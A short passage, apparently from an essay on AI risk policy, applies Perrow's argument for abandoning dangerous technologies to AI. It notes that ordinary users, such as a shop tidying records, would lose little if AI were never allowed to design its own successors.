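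Perrow's case for giving up a technology depended on how bad its worst accident could be and how easily people could do without it. That case could be stronger for some kinds of AI than for others. A shop that wants to tidy its customer records can use an existing model, and would lose very little if developers never let AI design its own successors.
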